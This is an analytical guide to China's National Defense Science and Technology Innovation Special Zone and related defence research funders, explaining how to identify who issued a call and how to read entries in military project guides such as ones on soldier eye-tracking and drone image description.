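# Public project guides and calls for proposals of China's National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone

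## What the Special Zone is and how to tell its calls from others

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区), or Special Zone, is a Chinese military programme that funds research proposed by universities, research institutes and companies. It has no territory, although its name uses the same word, 特区, as special economic zones such as Shenzhen. It comes under the Science and Technology Commission (S&T Commission) of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

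Little of what the programme issues is public. Other Chinese defence funders publish some of their project guides (指南), which list the research topics they will fund, and many of those topics overlap with the programme's. So anyone who finds a Chinese call for military AI research has to work out which funder issued it before using it as evidence.

### How the programme came about

Until 2016 the S&T Commission was part of the PLA's General Armament Department. The arms industry was then "enjoying a golden age of record revenues and profits", according to a chapter from NDU Press (2019). But Kim (2026) writes in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC* that monopolies and unregulated supplier relationships had weakened the PLA's bargaining power and slowed innovation. Kim is a lawyer who published the study independently, and it is a weak source, useful for little beyond the outline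 of the reform.

Xi Jinping dissolved the General Armament Department in 2016 as part of a wider reorganisation of the armed forces. A new Equipment Development Department (EDD) took over weapons development and procurement for all the services. The S&T Commission moved up to become one of fifteen organs directly under the CMC. Kim describes its job as the strategic management of defence science and the military use of emerging technologies. Kim repeats the usual comparison with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but warns that primary sources on the Commission's budget, staff and projects are limited.

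The Special Zone first appears in the record in 2018. The main account of who runs it is *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation*, an October 2020 article in The Diplomat by Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Clay called the programme a crucial part, since 2018, of the Commission's effort to draw civilian people and resources into defence projects. Clay wrote that it "appears to be" a research funding programme sponsored by the Commission's S&T Innovation Bureau, but stated without qualification that a National Defense Rapid Response Small Group, made up of CMC staff and Shenzhen government personnel, leads and manages it.

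More is known about that group than about the Special Zone itself, thanks to de La Bruyère's *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (2021), a paper for a US Naval Postgraduate School symposium. She calls the group the Rapid Response Team and compares it to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The team looks for commercial products with military potential, makes monthly field visits and issues requests for solutions, generally for delivery within six to twelve months. She counted at least 57 such requests from 2018 to 2020.

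A call from the S&T Commission is not necessarily a Special Zone call, because the Commission also seeks outside ideas in other ways. In September 2020, after accepting 755 ideas from the public online and by post, it held an open day in Beijing where 44 people from universities, institutes and companies met its leaders. Clay treats the open day and the Special Zone as separate mechanisms.

### Three funders with overlapping interests

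The EDD and the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) also issue calls that a reader could mistake for the Commission's. SASTIND is outside the CMC. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the introduction to its *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry*, describes SASTIND as a civilian agency that funds commercial and academic research in support of PLA requirements.

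The clearest public descriptions of what these bodies fund come from universities, which have to explain the schemes to their researchers. The table draws on Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南*, a list of funding schemes, and Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), a page on SASTIND's programmes.

| Funder | Position | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| S&T Commission | Military; directly under the CMC | New ideas with disruptive potential (Special Zone); quick military uses of commercial technology (Rapid Response requests) |
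| EDD | Military; directly under the CMC | Shared technologies for future equipment; conversion of outside inventions into equipment (慧眼行动, roughly "Keen Eye Action"); risky, original concepts (快速支持, "Rapid Support") |
| SASTIND | Civilian state agency | Basic research for defence; industrial technology for weapons production; civil space research; engines and explosives; spent nuclear fuel reprocessing |

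The EDD focuses on work closer to finished equipment. Its programme for shared technologies aims at readiness levels 4 to 6 on the usual nine-point scale, which range roughly from a component that works in the laboratory to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. SASTIND oversees the industry that builds the weapons.

The division does not hold for early, speculative research. Rapid Support funds original, high-risk work on new theories and concepts, which is hard to distinguish from the Special Zone's brief. The EDD added the scheme to its procurement portal at about the time the Special Zone issued its 2020 call, Spark Topics (火花课题), and Clay could not establish whether the two were connected. SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南（2018年）* (2018), the guide that CSET introduced to English readers, also overlaps with this work, with themes that include intelligent detection and autonomous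 control, as well as brain-machine intelligence.

Subject matter is therefore a poor way to identify a call's funder. SASTIND evidently expects overlap, since it tells applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research programmes and to submit each project through only one channel.

### Working out who issued a call

The issuing body's name, with the official document number if there is one, should decide the matter. Everything else is corroboration.

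SASTIND's 2018 guide is easy to identify because it opens with the agency's name and the date, June 2018, and its first paragraph places it within the national defence basic research plan. Relay notices, in which a university or local government passes on someone else's call, are harder to attribute. For example, 深圳市国防科工办 (2025), Shenzhen's defence industry office, issued a notice under its own name inviting local firms to apply for a subsidy. The first paragraph cites a SASTIND letter, numbered 局技函〔2025〕478号, as the office's authority, which helps distinguish the notice from a Special Zone call even though Clay reports that Shenzhen officials are involved in managing the Special Zone. Chinese official document numbers combine an abbreviation for the issuing office and document type, the year and a serial number, so readers can use them to trace the original even when the relay omits it.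 The subsidy also has little in common with the Special Zone. It rewards firms for products that already sell, and one route into the top class requires sales of 50 million yuan.

The programme's name is the next thing to check, and it is safest to search for it in Chinese. Clay writes "National Defense S&T Special Innovation Zone", while de La Bruyère uses three slightly different English versions within one table. Two similar names belong to other bodies:

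- The Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会) is a Party-state body that dates from 2023. Kim warns against confusing it with the CMC's commission (中央军委科学技术委员会). In Chinese, the characters 军委, "military commission", tell them apart.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Fund. OAPEN's *National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Fund* (2023), a funder record in an online library of open-access books, gives "National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone Project of China" as another name for it. The record offers no explanation for the match. Anyone who searches for Special Zone research by funder may end up with the Academy's projects instead.

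Project numbers are more useful for pointing to another funder than for confirming that a call came from the Special Zone. In Zhejiang Gongshang University's *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of topics in equipment pre-research (early work towards future equipment), the numbers have eleven digits and begin with 315. Equipment pre-research appears on the EDD's portal, so such a number points to the EDD. Numbers that begin with 614 are probably also for equipment pre-research. Northwest University (2018) posted fund topics with that prefix, including 61400010106, on modelling the behaviour of intelligent combat systems. *Quartz-enhanced photoacoustic spectroscopy employing pilot line manufactured custom tuning forks* lists 6141A02022124 in its funding statement, under a joint fund for equipment pre-research with the Ministry of Education.

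Identifying a program from letter codes takes more guesswork. The funding statement in *Shared and Unshared Feature Extraction in Major Depression During Music Listening* lists two codes, JCKY2019110B009 and 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252, and attributes both only to a "National Foundation in China". JCKY matches the initials of *jichu keyan* (基础科研, basic research), which is part of the name of SASTIND's plan, and JCJQ-JJ matches *jichu jiaqiang jijin* (基础加强基金, basic strengthening fund). These readings are inferred from the initials and aren't enough to attribute a project. None of these sources documents a number format for the Special Zone.

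The remaining clues are the portal and the contact office. A call on weain.mil.cn, the Weapons and Equipment Acquisition Information Net, comes through the EDD, which manages the site. Clay reports that an office in Beijing's Haidian District routinely accepts Spark Topics proposals for the Special Zone. A Haidian address is weak evidence by itself, since many of Beijing's universities and institutes are there too. The contact on a relay notice may be the university's own research office. At Beijing Institute of Technology, for example, that office organises applications to SASTIND, checks the proposals and formally submits them, so its telephone number would not help identify the funder.

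### The Rapid Response Small Group and the "173 Plan"

These checks do not resolve every case. Nanchang Hangkong University places the Rapid Response Small Group under the 173 Plan, a military basic-research programme, while Clay says it is in charge of the Special Zone. Both almost certainly mean the same group. The Chinese word 小组 can mean "small group" or "team", which explains why de La Bruyère gives the group a different English name.

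The university's entry is decent evidence that the S&T Commission set the group up, because it says so outright and the university has to deal with these schemes. It is much weaker evidence of a link to the 173 Plan, because it seems to run together descriptions of two schemes. It first describes a group that takes applications all year and wants fast commercial solutions, then moves straight to a fund for basic research led by young scientists, with a fixed list of topics and projects of up to three years. By contrast, most of the Rapid Response requests with a stated timeline in de La Bruyère's collection allow twelve months or less. Whoever compiled the university's list may have pasted a note about the group above a note about the fund. The list's numbering also jumps from 9 back to 3, which suggests careless editing.

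Clay's account has the advantage of describing the Special Zone directly, but it is one analyst's statement. The two accounts could both be true. The university never mentions the Special Zone, so it does not deny that the group runs it, and a group under the S&T Commission could serve more than one programme.

De La Bruyère is the better source on the group's origins. She worked from the group's own notices and from an introduction to it that a Shenzhen Party office published in April 2018. She says the S&T Commission established the first team in Shenzhen that year, and others followed in Chongqing and Dalian. Her account agrees with the other two sources on the parent body, but it does not establish which programme the group belongs to. She doesn't mention the 173 Plan, and she mentions the Special Zone only by listing its Expert Group as an additional organiser of four of the teams' six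 technology challenges. Those four date from December 2019 or January 2020, and one was a contest in docking drones in mid-air. The Special Zone and the Rapid Response Teams therefore worked together, but it is unclear whether one managed the other.

The safe course is to label Rapid Response requests as calls from the S&T Commission's Rapid Response Teams, and to add the Special Zone's name only where the call uses it. In de La Bruyère's data, only those four challenges do. The 57 requests may well have come from the same budget, but her list does not show this.

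Searches found no public page that uses "163 Plan" as a name for the Special Zone. Clay, de La Bruyère and Nanchang Hangkong University do not use the term at all. It could still be an internal label, and the funding statements of Chinese papers would be a sensible place to look for it. Until a document connects the number to the programme, "163" is worth trying as a search term but should not be used as the Special Zone's name. "173 Plan" should not be used either, because it is the name of a separate programme.

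### Whether the programme still runs

No public document found from 2025 or 2026 confirms that the Special Zone is still accepting proposals. Its sponsor, the CMC's S&T Commission, still appears to fund university research. A faculty page at China University of Mining and Technology lists an applied defence project funded by the Commission, number 2025-15918, scheduled to run from December 1, 2025 to November 30, 2026. The page does not name the Special Zone. The one-year term would suit a Rapid Response request, but many other grants also last a year.

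The programme may have continued under the same name, changed its name or merged into another of the Commission's schemes. The lack of newer publications is only weak evidence that it closed, because it published so little to begin with. Clay's description of it as an active programme is six years old, so anyone who relies on that description should give its date.

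## Where calls appear, who may apply and how

The most detailed public account of a Special Zone call is three sentences in Clay's 2020 article for The Diplomat. They describe Spark Topics, which the programme issued in April of that year. Applicants had to propose an idea that was innovative, had disruptive potential and met basic requirements of research integrity.

Clay explains only the second requirement, disruptive potential. An idea met it if it could "seize the S&T high ground", had key military applications or could bring revolutionary change in forms of combat. The test was loose because any one of the three was enough. A much better submarine battery might pass for its military use alone, although few people would call it disruptive.

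The definition also does not specify a subject. In a project guide, the funder chooses the topics and applicants propose ways to tackle them, but Spark Topics applicants apparently had to propose the topic too. Even the full text of the call might therefore list no technologies.

A new office in Beijing's Haidian District routinely accepted proposals. Clay mentions no closing date, and a standing office suggests there may not have been one. Clay also does not say who could apply, how much money was available or what form a proposal had to take.

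### The Open House Day

The public got a more direct way to contribute on September 12, 2020, when the S&T Commission invited people to Beijing for its first Open House Day for defence technology ideas (国防科技创新创意接待日). The Commission had released a monthly schedule for these events in July, according to Xinhua's *China invites public contributions to military technological innovation* (2020).

The Commission most likely accepted 755 ideas for consideration before the day, rather than selecting them as winners. Clay writes that it "verified and accepted" the ideas, while Xinhua reports that 755 research teams had signed up and submitted ideas. The figure therefore probably measures outside interest, not success.

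Only 44 people attended, or about one for every 17 ideas. Neither account explains how the Commission picked them, but Clay quotes its stated preference for younger researchers, organisations from outside the traditional arms industry, and work on intelligent military technologies, new weapon concepts and other disruptive ideas. After hearing the participants, the Commission's leaders told their offices what to follow up. Clay compares the event to the US Air Force's Pitch Day, where companies can leave with a contract, though nobody signed one in Beijing. Both accounts date from within weeks of the first event, so they cannot show whether the monthly schedule held.

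### Rapid Response requests and challenges

People could also reach the Special Zone by entering a contest. Its Expert Group helped organise four of the Rapid Response Teams' challenges, and de La Bruyère describes two of them. In the "Unlimited Smart Communication" challenge of January 2020, the organisers spread equipment through buildings, city blocks and underground passages. Teams had to connect it to a test platform, and their scores depended on how well they transmitted video and voice and on the average delay. The "Ground Sentinel" challenge, announced the same month, was for software that analyses surveillance images, including by recognising faces. The organisers gave priority to entrants who had already supported the security systems of national ministries or provinces.

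That preference is the closest thing to a published eligibility rule under the Special Zone's name. It favours established suppliers to the police and security services, which is odd for a programme meant to bring in newcomers. One contest is too little to generalise from, though.

The Rapid Response Teams often issue their ordinary requests in batches. The 57 that de La Bruyère collected came out on 20 dates, with seven on one day in April 2018. Of the 39 that give a delivery time, 29 allow twelve months. Three requests for the COVID-19 response allowed between 5 and 30 days. In some requests, such as one for 3D-printed repairs aboard ships, the teams told applicants to give priority to domestic materials, equipment and systems, which would count against a product built on foreign parts.

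### What university pages add

Web searches found no application form, eligibility rule or deadline for Spark Topics, and no university relay notice, which would be the obvious place to find them. The only university page they found that names the Rapid Response Small Group is Nanchang Hangkong University's funding list, which says the group takes applications year-round and handles them in batches.

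The same list suggests why relay notices are scarce. It gives web addresses for the calls of several military schemes, but for the 173 fund, which pays for basic research under the 173 Plan, it has only a note that the university's research office will pass the call on. If Special Zone calls are distributed the same way, they may reach researchers by email or on an internal network and never appear on a public page.

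A research office can also hold material that it is not allowed to post. SASTIND's guide for civil space research has a classified part, and researchers at Nanchang Hangkong have to visit the office to read it. The letters that funders give to such parts don't reliably show which are classified. In the civil space guide, part A is classified and part B is public. The 173 fund's guide has a small public part as well as parts A and B, so B evidently means something else there.

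### The other routes compared

Most public calls appear on the EDD's portal, the Weapons and Equipment Acquisition Information Net (WEAIN). The EDD's predecessor launched it in 2015, according to *中国の特色あるナショナル・ディフェンス・イノベーション・システム* (2025), a conference paper by the Japanese defence researcher Ogino on how China develops military equipment. By April 2023 WEAIN had carried more than 820,000 notices and had over 54,000 registered companies. Most of the notices are presumably for ordinary purchasing, so it is necessary to search the site by scheme name.

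Two of WEAIN's schemes, Rapid Support (快速支持) and Huiyan Action (慧眼行动, "Keen Eye"), take ideas from outside. The table's terms for them and for the 173 fund come from Nanchang Hangkong's list. The remaining rows are based on de La Bruyère's data, SASTIND's 2018 guide, one topic in the 2022 list that Zhejiang Gongshang University posted, and a notice from Shenzhen's defence industry office, *关于组织“揭榜挂帅”行动的通知*, which invites bids to solve listed technical problems.

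| Route and funder | Where to apply or ask | Who may apply | Money (yuan) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark Topics (Special Zone, S&T Commission) | Office in Haidian, Beijing | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Rapid Response requests (S&T Commission) | Rapid Response Teams | Suppliers of quick commercial solutions | Not known | Usually 12 months |
| 173 fund (173 Plan) | University research office | Mainly researchers under 45 | Key projects 2–3 million; general projects under 1 million | Up to 3 years |
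| Rapid Support, first stage (EDD) | WEAIN | Mainly researchers under 40 | 200,000–500,000 | 6–12 months |
| Rapid Support, second stage (EDD) | WEAIN | Mainly researchers under 45 | 1–2 million | 1–2 years |
| Huiyan, technology cultivation (EDD) | WEAIN | Holders of inventions with no earlier equipment funding | Usually up to 2 million | Up to 2 years |
| Huiyan, rapid application (EDD) | WEAIN | As above | Usually up to 10 million | Use in equipment expected within 1–2 years |
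| Pre-research on shared information systems, one 2022 topic (probably EDD) | University copy of the list | Not stated | Up to 2 million | 24 months |
| Basic and frontier research, 2018 (SASTIND) | Supervising department or local defence industry office | Permanent staff of associate senior rank or above | 500,000–5 million, by project type | 2–3 years |
| Bids for listed problems (Shenzhen) | City defence industry office | Lead organisation based in Shenzhen | Up to 30 million | Paid by milestone |

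The 173 fund and Rapid Support both "mainly" back people below a stated age, so older applicants are at a disadvantage but not excluded.

Rapid Support's first stage lets the EDD test an idea at low cost. The researcher has up to a year to show that the principle is feasible and work out a technical plan. If the EDD assesses the project favorably, the researcher can move to the second stage and work on the key technical problems. Researchers with stronger projects can apply directly for the second stage. The EDD reviews spending and results together at the end, without price audits or interim checks, which removes much of the paperwork that might deter a small laboratory.

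The scheme may include more than the two stages. Clay reported two categories on WEAIN in 2020, "rapid assistance" and "rapid conversion", the second meant to bring civilian technology into military use. The university's list at one point calls the projects it describes 快速扶持, "rapid assistance", so the ages and sums it gives probably apply only to that category.

### A public call with a closed application

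Even when a call is public, as with Huiyan, little of the application may be visible. The full text of one year's call would fit on a page. The EDD's *2023 年度“慧眼行动”创新成果征集公告* (军委装备发展部, 2023) invited submissions from local universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, private companies, local state firms and national laboratories, among others.

The EDD required an invention to be highly innovative, with its principle already shown to be feasible. The invention also had to have important military uses and be some way towards being usable. Finally, it could not have received equipment funding or been entered in a competition for an equipment project before. A Huiyan award therefore implies that the EDD had not previously paid for that piece of work, though it may have funded the applicant's other projects.

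An applicant then went through five steps:

1. Fill in the application using the EDD's template.
2. Use the Huiyan client software to export the application as a data package, along with a project ID.
3. Burn the package to a disc.
4. Deliver the disc in person to one of WEAIN's branch centres, through a channel approved for classified material, by 18:00 on June 30, 2023. The applicant could make no changes after that.
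5. Use the project ID to check progress on WEAIN over the internet.

Anyone could read the announcement, and applicants could check the result from an ordinary computer. But the software exported the proposal as a file for the applicant to deliver by hand, so it did not have to be sent over the internet. This precaution makes sense even for an invention from a civilian laboratory, since the application has to explain how the military could use it.

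A researcher outside China can therefore have access to a complete call but to none of the proposals made in response. In the Huiyan call, the sign of this is the phrase 按涉密渠道, "through a classified channel". The request for a disc is not enough to show it, because Shenzhen's defence industry office also asks for one, containing a Word file and scanned documents, alongside three paper copies.

WEAIN's listings can be partly closed too. In the portal's early years, the EDD released information on more than 2,000 projects, worth an estimated 6 billion yuan (US$870 million), and invited private companies to submit proposals. According to Zhou's *China opens military contracts worth billions of yuan to private companies*, a South China Morning Post article based on a PLA Daily report, 531 of the requirements involved classified information. An unnamed officer told the PLA Daily that including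 them could help set clearer standards for bids. It is unclear how much detail the website gave about them.

### What the rules mean for private firms

A private company that wants defence work has to deal with licences before any particular call. Ogino lists four that companies traditionally needed: a certified quality management system, a secrecy qualification, a licence for weapons research and production, and approval as an equipment supplier. In 2017 the authorities merged the quality certification with the supplier approval, leaving three.

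These licences govern the development and production of weapons, and it is not clear that every research call requires them. The Huiyan announcement does not mention any. But a company with no experience of handling classified material would still have to send its disc through a classified channel, and might need help from a cleared university or state firm.

SASTIND's 2018 guide states more explicitly that a private organisation leading a project must take on a partner from the military industry that might use the result. This gives the research a potential customer from the start. It also gives established arms companies a say in which newcomers can lead a bid, because a newcomer cannot do so without a willing partner.

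SASTIND's limits on team size make the partner rule more restrictive. The guide's larger projects, worth 3 to 5 million yuan, could have up to three participating organisations, but its exploratory projects, worth 1 to 3 million, could have only two. A private firm leading an exploratory project would therefore have filled its team once it found the compulsory partner, leaving no room for a university.

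Private firms also had to apply through the defence industry office of their local government. The public guide gives only the titles of the 17 larger tasks, so a firm had to ask its supervising department or that office for the key technologies, performance targets and expected outputs. Firms needed these details because SASTIND required a bid for one of these tasks to cover all of the research content and meet every target. Each supervising department could put forward only one lead applicant per task, so some bids would have been eliminated before SASTIND saw them.

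At Beijing Institute of Technology, the research office collects suggestions for topics and sends them to SASTIND, which assesses them and publishes the guide. The finance department checks the budget of each proposal. Each proposal then goes to SASTIND, which has an evaluation body review it. Successful applicants write a detailed task plan, which goes through another review. Because a university can suggest a topic and later apply to work on it, a topic's inclusion in a SASTIND guide doesn't necessarily show that the military asked for it.

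Shenzhen's rules on partners are nearly the opposite. The organisation that posed the technical problem may not join a bid, and bidders must have no direct connection with it. The lead bidder must do at least half of the work, mainly in Shenzhen, but can bring in partners from anywhere in China. A firm that knows no one in the arms industry would find these terms easier to meet, if it is based in the city.

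Competitions may be easier still, because entrants can often show what a product does instead of arguing for it on paper. Ogino notes that the PLA and the arms companies have begun running AI and drone contests open to outsiders. CSET found a wide range of hosts for military challenges, including the CMC's training department, the National University of Defense Technology and the Joint Logistics Support Force. Its findings draw only on public announcements and news reports, which cover a small part of military procurement.

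Such contests were still being announced in 2026, when 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, a research institute under China's industry ministry, sent seven universities an advance notice of one, *关于举办 2026 新域新质创新大赛的预通知* (2026). The contest's fields include AI and unmanned and counter-unmanned systems. The ministry oversees it and the Qingdao city government is a co-host, so it is not a Special Zone call. Provincial industry departments and universities can set up their own bodies to review projects and recommend some to the organisers.

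## What the guides ask for and how to read an entry

Searches have found no research topic from a Special Zone guide. The closest substitutes are four contests that the programme's Expert Group helped to organise, on subjects including drone docking, communications and surveillance. Four contests are a small sample, and their tasks may not resemble the research that the programme funds.

Clay names no technology for Spark Topics, and the preference for "intelligent military technologies" applies to the S&T Commission's Open House Day. A reader therefore has to use another funder's document to learn how to read a Special Zone guide.

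### A worked entry: eye control for soldiers

The best public text for this is the 2022 pre-research guide for shared information systems that Zhejiang Gongshang University posted. The 47-page guide covers equipment ranging from night-vision helmets to voltmeters. The posted copy doesn't name an issuer. Its project numbers suggest that the EDD issued it, but nothing connects it to the Special Zone.

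Every entry has the same fields. Here they are for entry 31511060102:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| 指南名称 (title) | Eye-movement interaction with implicit calibration |
| 研究方向 (research direction) | Military need, research content and the thing to build |
| 牵引指标 (targets) | Nine requirements, including at least 90% correct triggers and at most 5% false ones |
| 技术成熟度 (readiness level) | 5 |
| 成果形式 (outputs) | Prototype system, research report, invention patents |
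| 密级 (classification) | Public |
| 总经费限额 (total funding cap) | 2 million yuan |
| 支持家数 (number of winners) | 1 |
| 研究周期 (research period) | 24 months |
| 备注 (remarks) | Blank |

The research direction follows a formula used throughout the guide. 针对 ("in response to") introduces the need, 突破 ("break through") usually introduces the hard technical problems, and 研制 ("develop") introduces the product. Someone who knows little Chinese can find the important parts of an entry by searching for these three words.

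The need in this case comes from urban special operations. The funder wants soldiers to control equipment with their eyes so that their hands are free, and wants the control to be concealed, natural and intelligent. Eye tracking has many civilian uses, so this stated need is the entry's clearest evidence of a military purpose. It does not identify which unit wanted the technology or show whether any unit plans to buy it.

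In interface design, 目标选择 ("target selection") means picking an item on a display. The entry lists it alongside triggering commands as a human-machine interaction task. The literal English translation is easy to misread as choosing whom to shoot.

The research content explains the odd title. An eye tracker normally needs calibration, in which the user looks at a series of dots while the software learns how eye position relates to the point of gaze. A soldier in a street fight can't stop to do that. The winner therefore has to build a system that works with an augmented-reality helmet and calibrates itself without dots, special tools or the soldier's cooperation. The only reference to AI is the phrase 基于学习推理, "based on learning and inference", which describes how the system should estimate its calibration. The funder leaves the type of model and the training data to the bidder.

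The system has to locate the soldier's gaze to within 2.5 degrees. On a display 60 centimetres away, that is an error of about 2.6 centimetres, accurate enough for selecting large icons. At 50 metres the error is over two metres, too coarse to pick one person out of a group. This supports the reading that the soldier is operating a menu, not aiming a weapon.

The trigger rates are harder to interpret because the funder doesn't define them. The 5% could be the share of executed commands that are unwanted, or the share of ordinary glances that set off a command. The second reading is much less plausible, because people shift their gaze several times a second and a soldier would set something off every few seconds, but the entry doesn't rule it out. The entry also omits the test conditions, so a system might reach 90% on a seated volunteer and do far worse on someone running. These figures are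 goals for a future project, not evidence of what Chinese equipment could do in 2022.

The funder expects the project to end at readiness level 5, which means, roughly, that the technology works in conditions resembling real use. Nanchang Hangkong University describes the EDD's related programme for shared technologies in the same way, and adds that its results feed into later programmes. Even a successful project's technology would therefore need more development before it reached soldiers. The entry gives no starting level, so readers cannot tell how large a step the funder was paying for.

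The money column is in units of 10,000 yuan (万元), so the printed figure of 200 means 2 million yuan. This is the maximum, and the actual award could be lower. It is a poor measure of a project's importance, because some things cost more to make. For example, the same funder allows 20 million yuan for a 3 GHz processor. The maximum is also a total for all winners of an entry. Entry 31512010602, on cathodes for microwave devices, allows two winners and 6 million yuan, which they would presumably have to share.

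The entry limits the eye-tracking project to one winner and 24 months, but doesn't include the winner's name or a start date. To confirm that the project went ahead, a reader would need an award notice, or a later paper or patent that cites the project number.

### The project that is not on the list

The last of the nine targets requires the winner to help the lead organisation on project 31511060401 test their work as part of a larger system. That project does not appear in the public guide.

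Six other entries include the same instruction. They cover an earpiece for very noisy or silent conditions, a wearable device that warns of danger by vibrating, a night-vision helmet, a drone camera system, three-dimensional battlefield maps for command posts, and three-dimensional graphics for soldiers' own devices. Project 31511060401 therefore probably combines all seven into a single system for soldiers and their commanders. Its budget and targets are unknown.

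The caps on the seven entries total 23.2 million yuan, not counting the missing project, but someone who read only the eye-tracking entry would see a small interface project. It is worth searching a guide for every project number an entry mentions, to find both that project's own entry and any others that mention it.

Gaps in the numbering can point to missing entries too. The first seven digits seem to group projects by subject, with 3151106 for human-machine interaction and 3151108 for computer security. In the interaction group, the guide lists 31511060102 and 31511060202 but not 31511060101 or 31511060201. The guide's title limits it to public projects, and every row has "public" in the classification column, which would be pointless unless a fuller list had other values. The missing entries may well be classified, but the funder could also have dropped them or given the work to a chosen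 contractor without a competition.

### Entries on drones, target recognition and chips

The drone entry, 31511060202, deals with drones that can't send back good video when jamming leaves little bandwidth. The funder wants software in the drone's camera pod to recognise what is in the picture and send a description, using no more than 32 kilobytes per second. The software has to work with low-light, visible and thermal images and detect targets with at least 85% accuracy within 100 milliseconds. The funding cap is 5 million yuan.

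Another target is a BLEU-4 score of at least 30%. BLEU-4 measures how closely machine-written text matches a reference text by comparing runs of up to four words. An accurate message can use different words from the reference, so a score of 30% does not mean that 30% of the messages are correct. The entry is evidence of interest in AI for reconnaissance, but it is weak evidence of interest in autonomous weapons because it does not require the drone to navigate or attack by itself.

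The night-vision helmet (31511060105) has much more precise test conditions than the eye tracker. In low-light mode, with visibility of 8 kilometres and almost no light, it must allow recognition of a moving soldier at 100 metres and of a light vehicle, seen from the side, at 180 metres. In thermal mode the distances rise to 180 and 350 metres. The funder lists "combat target recognition" among the key technologies but sets no accuracy rate for recognition software, so the distances could just describe how far away the wearer can make out a target through the helmet. A keyword search for target recognition would return this entry, though it may involve little AI. The requirement that all core components be Chinese-made is clearer evidence of what the funder wants.

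Entry 31513010107 comes closest to weapons. It calls for a processor that computes inside the memory, which saves the energy normally spent on moving data. The chip is intended for a platform that has to save power while it keeps watch for long periods, then needs more computing performance when it enters a "strike state" (打击状态). At its higher precision, the chip has to perform 50 trillion operations per second at no less than 5 trillion per watt, so it can draw at most 10 watts. The winner also has to demonstrate real-time target detection and recognition at 30 frames per second or more.

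A platform that waits, recognises a target and switches to a strike state could be a loitering munition, a smart mine, an unattended gun, or a sensor that passes targets to a weapon elsewhere. The entry does not specify the platform or whether a person would approve the strike. "Strike state" is still a strong clue to the purpose, but anyone who read only the title, which is about mixed-precision processors, would miss it.

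AI also appears in entries with no direct link to combat. Entry 31512050306 requires the winner to train software that finds cracks and other defects in electronic parts with at least 99% accuracy, and to give it to the industry free of charge. Calling both this and the drone entry "military AI" would be correct but not very informative.

### What SASTIND's topic titles leave out

SASTIND's June 2018 guide, titled *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects (2018)* in CSET's English translation, covers similar subjects in far less detail. It has a theme on intelligent detection, identification and autonomous control, with the stated aim of bringing machine learning, big data and intelligent sensing into the defence industry. One of its topics is target recognition and tracking in complex scenes, with help from cloud computing. The guide gives only the topic's title,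 so the targets could be people, ships or missiles, whereas the drone entry in the 2022 guide specifies the sensors, accuracy, delay and bandwidth.

The public text never mentions unmanned systems, although "autonomous control" in the theme's name suggests drones. The one flight-control topic is adaptive control for space launch rockets. Another topic covers methods for "intelligent inference and decision-making" in a multi-domain virtual battlefield, which sounds like AI for command or war games. The next theme includes control methods that combine human and machine intelligence, and exoskeletons that adapt to the wearer.

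Firms had to request the full technical targets through official channels, and these targets cover only the 17 larger "key tasks", such as the rocket controls and the exoskeletons. The topics on battlefield decision-making and cloud-assisted target recognition are among the 24 smaller "incubation areas", for which SASTIND wanted theories, methods and explanations of mechanisms. These topics may have no unpublished specification, possibly because the funder did not yet know what to specify.

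References to a 2019 version of this guide may well be to the same document. SASTIND barred applications from anyone who would be running one of its basic-research projects in 2019, so the new work was probably due to start that year. No separate 2019 guide has been found. Giving the month also helps to distinguish this guide from another that SASTIND issued in February 2018, *军工智能制造专项行动计划项目指南（第一批）*. That guide lists 23 research directions in intelligent manufacturing, meaning better design tools, machines and production lines for arms factories.

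The word 智能 ("intelligent") is an unreliable marker of AI. One task in the June guide concerns "intelligent" control of how a window, probably the cover that protects a radar or missile seeker, transmits electromagnetic waves. That could involve only materials and electronics, with no machine learning.

Translation can also mislead in the other direction. The English version of SASTIND's guide has a task on "intelligent fixed decryption" of electronic documents, which looks like code-breaking. The Chinese term, 定解密, normally refers to deciding which documents to classify and which to declassify, so the task is almost certainly about managing secret files. The first subject area that Nanchang Hangkong University lists for the 173 fund is 军事智能, which means military AI, though a dictionary might translate it as "military intelligence". The Chinese word for intelligence in the sense of spying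 is 情报.

### Open calls, topic lists and specifications

These documents differ mainly in how much the funder decides before anyone applies. An open call for ideas, which Spark Topics appears to have been, lets applicants choose the subject. Readers can infer from such a call that the funder wants riskier or more original work, but not that it wants a particular technology, such as drone swarms. They could infer that from the accepted proposals if those were published.

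An open call may still name broad fields. One civilian example is *国家重点研发计划颠覆性技术创新重点专项2025年度项目申报指引*, a 2025 call for disruptive technology under China's National Key R&D Programme. The organisers state that they set no guide to projects or topics, but they list priority fields, one of which is AI and information systems. If the full text of Spark Topics becomes public, it might contain a similar list. A mention of AI there would show only that the funder was willing to consider AI proposals.

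Funders sometimes ask what problems need solving before they invite proposals. In its call for project needs for 2023, Shenzhen's defence industry office invited arms institutes, universities and companies to suggest what the city should fund. The AI section covers algorithms, intelligent control software, and unmanned systems and equipment. The office based the fields partly on industries Shenzhen had already chosen to promote, so the list reflects the city's economic plans as well as any military demand.

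A topic list, such as SASTIND's, is better evidence of interest in a subject, because the funder names the subject and offers money for it. But it is hard to infer the technology's intended use from the list, since titles tend to be broad enough to cover either a laboratory study or a weapon component. The budget and expected outputs are often the only way to tell which is more likely.

Some guides fall between a topic list and a specification. *2025年度群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室开放基金指南* is the 2025 guide to a fund for outside researchers, run by a national key laboratory for swarm collaboration and autonomy. Its first topic is how unmanned systems can share radio frequencies and stay connected during electronic warfare. The laboratory describes the problem in some depth and wants at least three technical reports, two papers and working source code, for no more than 200,000 yuan. But it sets no figure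 for how well the network must resist jamming. The required papers are useful to readers outside the project because they may contain results that the guide could not.

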